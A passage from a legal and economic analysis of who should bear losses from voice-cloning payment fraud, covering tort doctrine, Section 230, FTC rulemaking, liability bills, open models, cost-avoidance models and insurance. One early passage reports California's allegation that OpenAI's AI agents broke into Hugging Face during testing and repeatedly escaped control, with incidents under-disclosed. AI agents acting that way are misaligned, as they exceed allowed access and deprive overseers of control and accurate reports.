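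Even a successful claim against the developer might recover little. Suppose a jury assigned 60% of the fault to the fraudster, 30% to the company for paying without a call-back and 10% to the developer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer would owe $90,000 of the $900,000.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, will test how courts treat foreseeability when AI causes harm. It concerns a July attack in which about 700 of the company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with limited human direction) broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and says OpenAI tested models that it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other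 incidents*).

The state's evidence includes earlier incidents. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

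If the court accepts that past incidents made the attack foreseeable, victims of voice cloning could make a similar argument based on past complaints. But OpenAI was running the agents itself, so there was no criminal customer between it and Hugging Face. The state is also suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, seeking court orders, restitution and penalties of $2,500 per violation, so it does not have to prove a private negligence claim. According to Smalley's report, the complaint distinguishes the test models from OpenAI's public ones, which do have safeguards.

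Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI is closer to a payment fraud case in that it involves an alleged criminal user. The suit includes negligence and strict liability claims and mentions the alleged use of ChatGPT by a man accused of a mass shooting, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. A ruling for Florida could establish that a user's crime does not protect the developer from liability. It would be a weaker precedent for stolen money, because the deaths Florida describes are a kind of harm that tort law has long compensated.

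### Money without injury

A claim against a known developer is weakest on the economic loss rule, under which negligence and product liability law usually do not compensate purely financial losses. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, nearby businesses sued for lost income. California's Supreme Court rejected their claim in the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), although their losses were not in doubt. Judges worry that without the rule, a single careless act could create liability to an almost unlimited number of people.

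Lawsuits over stolen card data resemble payment fraud cases more closely, because they too involve a company's lax security, a criminal and a victim who bears the loss. When hackers broke into the payment processor Heartland, the banks that had issued the cards had to replace them and refund fraudulent charges. In Lone Star National Bank v. Heartland (2013), the Fifth Circuit let the banks' negligence claim proceed under New Jersey law, reasoning that Heartland could have identified in advance the group of banks it might harm. The Seventh Circuit rejected a similar claim against the grocery chain Schnucks in 2018, under Illinois and Missouri law.

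Even the Heartland reasoning would be difficult for the company to use. A card processor knows which banks issue the cards it handles, but a voice-cloning developer's potential victims include anyone with a phone. The company could argue that having its money stolen is more like losing property than losing expected profits. The argument is reasonable, and a sympathetic court might accept it, but the banks in the card cases had also paid for thefts, and the Seventh Circuit still ruled against them.

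The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does not cover this loss either. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI, but it compensates people only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Under its preamble, pure economic loss does not by itself create liability. A customer tricked by a cloned voice into sending her savings to a fraudster therefore cannot use the directive to recover the money, and a company cannot claim at all because the directive compensates only natural persons. The European Commission also proposed rules to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but it withdrew them in 2025. Victims must therefore rely on national law on negligence or fraud.

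### Does Section 230 protect a cloning service?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason people usually cannot sue a social network over another user's post. A developer could argue that Section 230 protects it too, because the fraudster supplied the voice sample and the words, and its software was only a neutral tool.

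The Consumer Federation of America argues that Section 230 immunity ends where a service helps to create the content. The user uploads a few seconds of speech, and the company's model produces a new, longer recording. The complaint relies on a 2008 Ninth Circuit decision that denied Roommates.com immunity for answers it had required users to give about matters such as sex and sexual orientation. It also cites Lemmon v. Snap (2021), in which the same court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, because their claim concerned the product's design.

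This argument is persuasive for a cloned voice, because the developer's software made the sound that deceives the victim. It is less persuasive for an AI chatbot that only corrects the spelling in a fraudster's email. The complaint also relies on a clause that preserves consistent state laws, but this adds little because the next sentence of the statute bars liability under inconsistent ones. Section 230 therefore looks like a smaller obstacle than the economic loss rule, though a victim would have to pay lawyers to litigate both issues.

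### The FTC's abandoned proposal

In March 2024 the FTC proposed a rule that would have applied the reasoning in *Neovi* to impersonation. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) would have made it illegal for a business to supply goods or services that it knew, or had reason to know, someone would use for unlawful impersonation. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, presented the wider package as a response to scams that used AI, including voice cloning.

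"Reason to know" is a broader standard than actual knowledge. In Studco, the credit union escaped liability because nobody had proved that an employee actually knew about the mismatched names. Under a "reason to know" standard, a cloning company that had received many complaints could not have defended itself by saying it hadn't read them.

Industry groups argued that this part of the proposal would force companies to police their customers and discourage useful products, and one think tank asked whether Section 230 already protected some AI tools (Federal Register, 2024). Some opponents of this part, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, supported the separate plan to ban impersonation of individuals. The FTC argued that supplying the means for deception was already illegal, so the rule would impose no new compliance costs.

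In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with supplier liability "at this time". It had already left a similar provision out of its original impersonation rule. If the FTC was right about existing law, dropping the provision did not make careless supply legal. But the decision affected victims, because the FTC can ask a court for penalties and compensation when a company breaks one of its rules. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a later petition asking the agency to investigate cloning companies and resume work on impersonation of individuals.

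### Bills written for rogue agents

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that existing law covers AI agents that act on their own, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Most of the proposals in Congress in late 2026 respond to that concern:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
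- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
- Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care for AI companies, in a draft that would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

None of these proposals appears to have become law. The Hawley–Murphy bill would do little for the company in the running case, because the fraudster deceived a clerk and no AI agent hacked anything. Trahan's draft seems more promising because it covers suits by third parties, but it would help a defrauded company only if it counts financial loss as harm. A federal duty of care might help, or it might remove state claims without creating a private right to sue.

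The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, is broader because it would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. California has already barred developers from using an AI's autonomy as a defense. Developers can still make their main argument in a fraud case, which is that a human criminal was in charge.

### Openly released models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can run it on their own computer. Once a fraudster has a copy, the developer cannot see what the fraudster generates or cut off access, and the fraudster can often remove any consent check or watermark. An expert might recognize which model made a voice, but that would not show who ran it or whether someone had modified it.

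The victim would have to argue that releasing the model was negligent. In 2024, Microsoft described its voice-cloning system VALL-E 2 as a research project that it had no plans to release. Developers can therefore choose to withhold a model, but a court would hesitate to call every public release negligent when researchers and small companies use the same models lawfully. The new European directive mostly excludes free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity.

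There may also be no developer left to sue. The company Coqui released XTTS, a model that could clone a voice from about six seconds of audio, and shut down in early 2024. Copies of the model remained online.

Open models weaken claims against other companies too, because any commercial service can argue that the fraudster would have used a free model if it had refused. Claburn reports that the Consumer Reports study's author acknowledged that open-source cloning complicates matters. The argument is stronger when the fraudster was an organized group like the one in the New York indictment than when the fraudster was an amateur who needed a simple website.

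### Would the developer's insurance pay?

A large AI company could easily pay $900,000, but a small voice-cloning business might depend on its own liability insurance. The AI exclusions that the Insurance Services Office introduced in January 2026 probably matter little here, because they apply to general liability policies, which were unlikely to cover a claim over a stolen wire transfer anyway.

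The more relevant policy is technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers financial losses that a company's products or services cause to others. W. R. Berkley, whose subsidiary is resisting the First Farmers claim, has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors and omissions and other policies. It excludes any claim arising from the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, so a voice-cloning company that accepted it would have almost no cover for what it sells.

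A victim who won in court might still not be paid if the business had failed. Neovi filed for bankruptcy a year after its check service, Qchex, closed. Its owner and chief operating officer set up another company, which hired all of Neovi's employees and launched a new check service.

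## What each allocation of loss gives people reason to do

Whoever bears the loss from a fraudulent wire transfer has a reason to prevent the next one. If the defrauded company pays, it has reason to phone the finance chief's usual number before sending money. If the bank pays, it has reason to check whose account will receive the money. A voice-cloning company that never pays has little financial reason to check whose voice it is copying.

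### The cheapest cost avoider

Lawyers who study these incentives often look for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent a loss, or get someone else to prevent it, at the lowest cost. The idea comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi.

*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) contrasts its strict liability test with the usual economic test for negligence, named after Judge Learned Hand. Under the Hand test, people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the loss it could be expected to prevent, and the court has to compare the two costs itself. Under the strict liability test, the court only decides which party was better placed to make that comparison and act on it. That party bears the loss, whether or not it was careful.

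The advantage of making a company bear its own losses is that a court needs to know less. The company can decide to confirm wires above $10,000 by phone and skip the call for smaller ones, and no judge has to work out whether $10,000 was the right threshold.

Several parties handle each payment. *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* argues that no single party is likely to be the cheapest cost avoider for card fraud, so prevention requires them to coordinate. The same is probably true of wire transfers.

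### Three principles for payment losses

In 1987 Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin proposed three principles for dividing losses between banks and consumers. Loss spreading favors placing a loss on the party that can most cheaply absorb it or share it among many people. Loss reduction favors placing the loss on the party that can prevent it. Loss imposition favors rules that are cheap to enforce.

| Party | Can it spread the loss? | How can it prevent the loss? | Is it cheap to make it pay? |
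|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Poorly, without insurance | By calling a number on file | Yes, since its money has already gone |
| Bank | Well, across its customers | By checking names and holding odd payments | Yes, if the refund rule is simple |
| Insurer | Very well | Indirectly, through prices and conditions | Only if the policy is clear |
| AI developer | Well if large, poorly if small | By checking consent and blocking misuse | No, since the victim must first identify the tool |

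Cooter and Rubin concluded that a bank should bear the whole loss if it alone can prevent it. If the consumer can also prevent it, they favored "strict and divided liability, with a relatively low limit on the consumer portion" (quoted in Facciolo, *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses*). By "strict" they meant that nobody should have to decide who was careless.

They were writing about consumers and invalid payments, so their answer does not necessarily apply to a company whose clerk orders a wire. Facciolo also describes Ronald Mann's later argument that the operator of a payment system should usually bear the loss, because technology and system design prevent fraud best. That argument is convincing for name checks, which only banks can carry out, but less so for a faked video call, because the clerk can phone a colleague more easily than a bank can.

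### A model of 10,000 firms

Some invented figures show how the precautions interact. Suppose that 10,000 firms each face a 2% chance per year of losing $1,000,000 to an impersonator, for a total expected loss of $200 million a year. Call-backs cost each firm $3,000 a year, or $30 million in total, and stop 70% of the frauds. Name checks cost the banks $10 million a year and stop half of the remaining frauds.

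| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining fraud | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200 million | $200 million |
| Call-backs only | $30 million | $60 million | $90 million |
| Name checks only | $10 million | $100 million | $110 million |
| Both | $40 million | $30 million | $70 million |

Name checks prevent more fraud per dollar than call-backs, but call-backs alone lead to a lower total cost than name checks alone. Using both costs the least. If a court picked a single cheapest cost avoider and so got only one precaution, the total cost would be at least $20 million a year higher than with both.

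The totals include stolen money as a loss to society, although the thief still has it. They also do not account for thieves who fail at one firm and then try another.

### When the payer bears the loss

An uninsured firm in the model has an expected loss of $20,000 a year. Call-backs would reduce that by $14,000 and cost $3,000, so a firm that understood its risk would make them. There is no moral hazard, because nobody refunds the firm's losses.

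Many firms may not understand the risk, though. With a 2% chance of loss each year, a firm would wait fifty years on average for its first one, so most managers would never learn from experience that the calls were worth making.

Banks have no direct reason to pay for name checks under this rule. Checks costing $1,000 would save another $3,000 for each firm that already makes call-backs, so banks could sell the service. But the receiving bank also has to take part, and the payer is not its customer. Studco, for example, had no practical way to pay a small credit union in Virginia to review its own warnings.

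### When the bank refunds the payer

If banks must refund every victim, they have a strong reason to introduce name checks, which cost $10 million and save them $100 million. But the firms lose their reason to make call-backs, because a firm that always gets its $1,000,000 back gains nothing by spending $3,000 to protect it. The total cost is $110 million, $40 million more than with both precautions.

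A small excess would not fix this. With name checks in place, call-backs lower a firm's yearly risk from 1% to 0.3%. For the calls to be worth $3,000, the firm would have to bear about 43% of each loss:

*$3,000 ÷ 0.007 ≈ $429,000.*

Cooter and Rubin's low limit, like Britain's £100 excess, therefore suits consumers better than companies. Mann suggested that consumers stay careful even when the law protects them fully, because getting a refund is a nuisance and they may doubt that the bank will pay. Making them bear more of the loss might not help much. Facciolo retells a blog post about a couple who didn't notice for five years that a pornography website was taking $75 a month from their bank account.

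There is little sign so far that the British scheme has made customers careless, but its average refund was about £1,050, so it is weak evidence about million-dollar wires. A bank that bore every loss on sums that large might delay or refuse many honest payments. It would also risk refunding a company that sends money to an accomplice and then reports a deepfake.

### Dividing the loss

Suppose firms and banks share each loss in fixed proportions. Call-backs are worthwhile for firms only if they bear at least 43% of the loss. Name checks cost banks $10 million and prevent $30 million of fraud once firms are making call-backs, so they are worthwhile for banks only if banks bear at least a third. An even split gives both sides reason to take precautions. Under an 80:20 split, whichever side bears 20% has no financial reason to take its own. Real legislators would not know these figures and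 could easily choose the wrong split.

A rule based on what the firm did would be less sensitive to such errors. The firm would bear the whole loss if it did not call a number on file, and otherwise the banks would bear it. With name checks in place, a firm would expect to lose $10,000 a year if it skipped the calls, so it would spend the $3,000 to make them. The banks would face the remaining $60 million of fraud and would spend $10 million to halve it. The total cost would be $70 million, the lowest in the model.

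American card networks used a similar rule to spread chip cards. Under the "liability shift" that Cooper and Zywicki describe in *Chips, PINs, and the Law and Economics of Payment Card Fraud*, merchants and card issuers that did not adopt chip technology became liable for fraud losses. The networks did this without a government order. *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* argues more generally that private parties know enough to design better prevention than a public body could.

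Levitin (2011), in *Private Disordering*, trusts the networks less. He argues that card fraud losses often fall on whoever is least likely to leave when costs rise, rather than on the party that could avoid the losses most cheaply. This risk seems at least as great in business banking, where the bank usually writes the account agreement.

A rule based on call-backs is also easier to apply than one based on ordinary care, because a phone log can often show whether someone called a particular number. With both precautions in place, 30 frauds a year remain in the model. If the two sides together spent $300,000 on lawyers in each one, the total would be $9 million, nearly half of the $20 million that society gains by adding name checks to call-backs. The rule would still leave some moral hazard, because a clerk who had made the required call would have less reason to look into anything else that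 seemed odd.

### When the developer pays for every fraud

Suppose one developer's voice-cloning tool is used in 30% of the frauds. The developer can block misuse, perhaps by checking that the speaker has consented. 80% of the fraudsters it turns away switch to another tool, and the rest give up.

With no other controls, the tool is used in $60 million of fraud. Blocking that use prevents a fifth of the fraud, which saves society $12 million. But a developer that must pay for every fraud involving its tool saves the full $60 million, because the other $48 million of fraud is now committed with other developers' tools.

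The amounts shrink as other people take precautions, assuming that call-backs and name checks stop this tool's frauds as often as any others:

| Other precautions | Society saves if 80% switch | Society saves if 40% switch | Developer's bill falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12 million | $36 million | $60 million |
| Call-backs only | $3.6 million | $10.8 million | $18 million |
| Name checks only | $6 million | $18 million | $30 million |
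| Both | $1.8 million | $5.4 million | $9 million |

These figures leave out the cost of blocking. If blocking costs $5 million a year, it is clearly worthwhile when nobody else takes precautions. Once firms and banks take precautions and 80% of fraudsters switch, society spends $5 million to save $1.8 million. The developer would still block misuse, because its own bill falls by $9 million. If only 40% switch, blocking barely pays for itself.

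The gap depends only on how many fraudsters switch:

*developer's saving ÷ society's saving = 1 ÷ (1 − share who switch).*

At 80%, the developer saves five times as much as society does, and at 40%, about 1.7 times as much. A developer that bears the full loss may therefore spend too much on safeguards or withdraw a useful product.

This calculation slightly understates the benefit of strict liability because it covers only one developer. Fraudsters who switch tools add to other developers' liability, which gives those developers reason to block misuse too. As more developers do so, fraudsters have fewer tools to switch to, and each block prevents more fraud.

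Openly released models limit this process, and strict liability mainly encourages their developers not to release them. Withholding new models would deprive lawful users of them without removing the copies that fraudsters already have.

Liability also gives developers without much money too little reason to prevent fraud. A company with $3 million in assets has at most $3 million to lose, so it would not spend $5 million on a block, even one that saved society $12 million. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about AI disasters. Once the damages exceed what a company and its insurer can pay, further harm no longer affects the company's finances.

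Payers would probably stay careful if only this developer were liable. A firm would still bear the other 70% of its expected loss, and call-backs would save it $4,900 a year even with name checks in place. If cloning tools were used in 90% of frauds and every developer always paid, that saving would fall to $700, and the firm would have no financial reason to make the calls.

Ordinary causation rules would distort the developer's incentives in a different way. If 80% of fraudsters would have switched to another tool when blocked, the loss would probably have happened anyway, so the developer pays nothing. If only 40% would have switched, the developer pays for the whole loss. Making it pay only the preventable share, 20% in the first case and 60% in the second, would make its saving from blocking fraudsters equal to society's. But a court would need reliable evidence of how often fraudsters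 switch, and nobody appears to have measured this.

### Negligence with a safe harbor

A legislature could make developers liable for carelessness but protect those that adopt listed safeguards, an arrangement called a safe harbor. Payers would bear losses when the developer had complied, so they would still have reason to make call-backs.

The result would depend heavily on which safeguards are on the list. If both other precautions were in place, a developer facing full liability would spend up to $9 million to qualify, even if the safeguards prevented only $1.8 million of fraud. Cheap checks, such as comparing a user's recording with a script, are therefore the best candidates. The law would have to require a check that works, unlike Speechify's.

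Logs of generated audio belong on the list too, because the protection would offset a developer's reason not to keep them.

A developer inside the safe harbor has little reason to do more than the listed checks, even after fraudsters find a way around them. It also has no reason to limit how widely it sells the tool. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2003) separates how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Negligence law mainly affects how careful they are, because someone who takes proper care does not pay for the accidents that still happen.

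The legislature would have to decide separately how to treat open models. A developer that released its weights could not comply with a safe harbor that required account checks and logs, but if open models were exempt, more fraudsters would switch to them. Small developers could afford cheap safeguards, but the threat of liability would have little effect on one with no assets, so a regulator might have to enforce the requirements before anyone lost money.

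The table compares the five allocations, assuming that 80% of fraudsters switch and the developer's block costs $5 million. In the two developer rows, payers bear the losses the developer does not, and the safe harbor requires the same block.

| Who bears the loss | Precautions it encourages | Total cost | Main moral hazard | Open models and developers unable to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Call-backs | $90 million | Banks and developers can ignore the risk | No pressure on either |
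| Bank | Name checks | $110 million | Payers stop making call-backs | No pressure on either |
| Developer, strictly | Blocking, with call-backs by payers | $91.4 million | Payers relax if developers cover most frauds | Discourages open release; insolvent developers escape |
| Developer, if outside a safe harbor | The listed safeguards, with call-backs by payers | $91.4 million | Developers do only what the list requires | Open models need an exemption or face liability; cheap safeguards suit small firms |
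| Shared: payer if it made no call-back, otherwise bank | Call-backs and name checks | $70 million | Payers do little beyond the call | No pressure on either, but less fraud gets through |

The $1.4 million difference between the first and third rows is too small to mean much. If only 40% of fraudsters switched, developer liability would bring the total down to $84.2 million. If the law required banks to run name checks even though they bore no loss, payer liability would produce the same $70 million total as the shared rule.

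### Can insurers make their customers careful?

Legislators might not need to choose the precautions if insurers could do it. Supporters of "regulation by insurance" expect insurers to charge careful customers less and refuse to cover reckless ones. This reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this net reduction a "net regulatory effect".

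In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to work out how to expand the cyber insurance market, expecting insurers to reward good security with lower premiums, as they do for smoke detectors. The market grew, but according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same as before.

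Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect liability insurance for AI companies to go the same way, for several reasons:

- Companies often keep incidents quiet, and a victim may never learn that AI was involved.
- Attackers change their methods, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones.
- Insurers rely on questionnaires, which can show that a company uses a safeguard but not whether it works.
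- Nobody has good evidence about which AI safeguards work best.

They also warn that insurers can reduce liability without reducing harm. After a cyberattack, for example, the lawyers an insurer supplies may discourage investigators from recording what went wrong, because a plaintiff could use the record in court.

Trout (2026) replied directly in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, saying that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some controls to require, including multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he did the research before joining it and without its funding. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

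Trout's evidence on pricing is weaker. He notes that cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in 2017, despite two large attacks that year. But he puts the usual target for that share at 40% to 60% and treats anything below 40% as a sign of overpricing. He also acknowledges that exclusions and low sublimits contributed to the industry's profits, and an insurer can stay profitable by refusing to pay for large losses without preventing any of them.

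The two sides also disagree about what caused a surge in claims that led insurers to double or triple some premiums. Trout blames the pandemic, which few insurers had foreseen. The pandemic cannot be the whole explanation if, as Schwarcz and Wolff report, ransomware claims were already surging in 2019.

Trout's best reply is that even crude premiums can discourage risky activity, because a company pays more as it grows. This works poorly for voice cloning, where most customers are honest. If a developer split a $9 million annual bill equally among a million subscribers, each would pay $9 more a year. Some honest customers, such as podcasters, might cancel over the increase, but it would not deter anyone hoping to steal $1,000,000.

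### Insuring the payer and insuring the developer

The skeptics' objections apply much less to a company's own crime insurance. A company knows when it has lost money in a wire transfer, and its insurer learns of the loss when the company claims. Insurers also know that an inexpensive precaution, calling back to confirm payment instructions, stops many of these frauds. Their main difficulty is finding out whether staff make the calls.

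In the model, suppose a firm buys $2,000,000 of cover with a $50,000 retention, and the banks run no name checks. Call-backs save the firm only $700 a year in retentions, but they save the insurer $13,300 in expected payments. The insurer could afford to give careful firms a large discount. But if it relied on a questionnaire to identify them, every firm would have reason to claim the discount, and some would claim it without making the calls.

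With a call-back condition, the insurer does not need to know in advance whether a firm will make the calls, because it can check the phone log when the firm claims. A firm that ignores the condition is effectively uninsured and expects to lose $20,000 a year, while a firm that complies spends $3,000 on calls and expects to lose another $300 in retentions. This is a fairly simple form of regulation by insurance, although a low sublimit would weaken it.

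Insurers might reduce fraud losses further by monitoring payments as they happen. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once the monitoring started. A crime insurer could offer a discount to firms whose payment software will not release a wire to a new account until someone logs a call to verify it. But the drivers had volunteered, so the effect might not appear among firms whose policies required them to take part.

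Developers are much harder to regulate through insurance, because they first need a reason to buy it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a proposed approach to AI in California, argues that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause unless the law makes them liable. Victims of payment fraud currently have little prospect of winning a claim against a developer.

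If legislators created that liability, insurers might not want to cover it. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that insurers lack reliable data on AI losses and fear very large ones, and that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead.

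In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) think such worries are exaggerated. They expect AI cover to develop like cyber insurance, which started small and grew into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may be right about the supply of cover, but a large insurance market can pay for losses without preventing them, as skeptics complain about cyber insurance.

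In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that making AI companies strictly liable could raise the cost of insurance so much that the rule harms the people it is meant to protect. This concern seems particularly relevant to wire fraud, because a company's own insurer can ask how large its wire transfers are, while a developer's insurer would have to estimate the losses of anyone who might be defrauded.

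A legislature could require developers to carry insurance so that victims would have someone to collect from. Trout favors a mandate only for large developers and catastrophic risks, where he expects insurers to do the most good. He accepts that insurers face "significant additional hurdles" with deliberate misuse and crime. Voice-cloning fraud is a crime and, by his standards, a routine risk, so even the leading argument for regulation by insurance gives little reason to expect much from that approach here.

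Better records would help insurers and legislators. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require reports of AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data. For payment fraud, a useful report would record which tool made the voice, whether anyone called a number on file, and whether the account name matched. The FBI counted 135 business email compromise complaints with an AI connection in 2025, far too few to price a voice-cloning company's liability.
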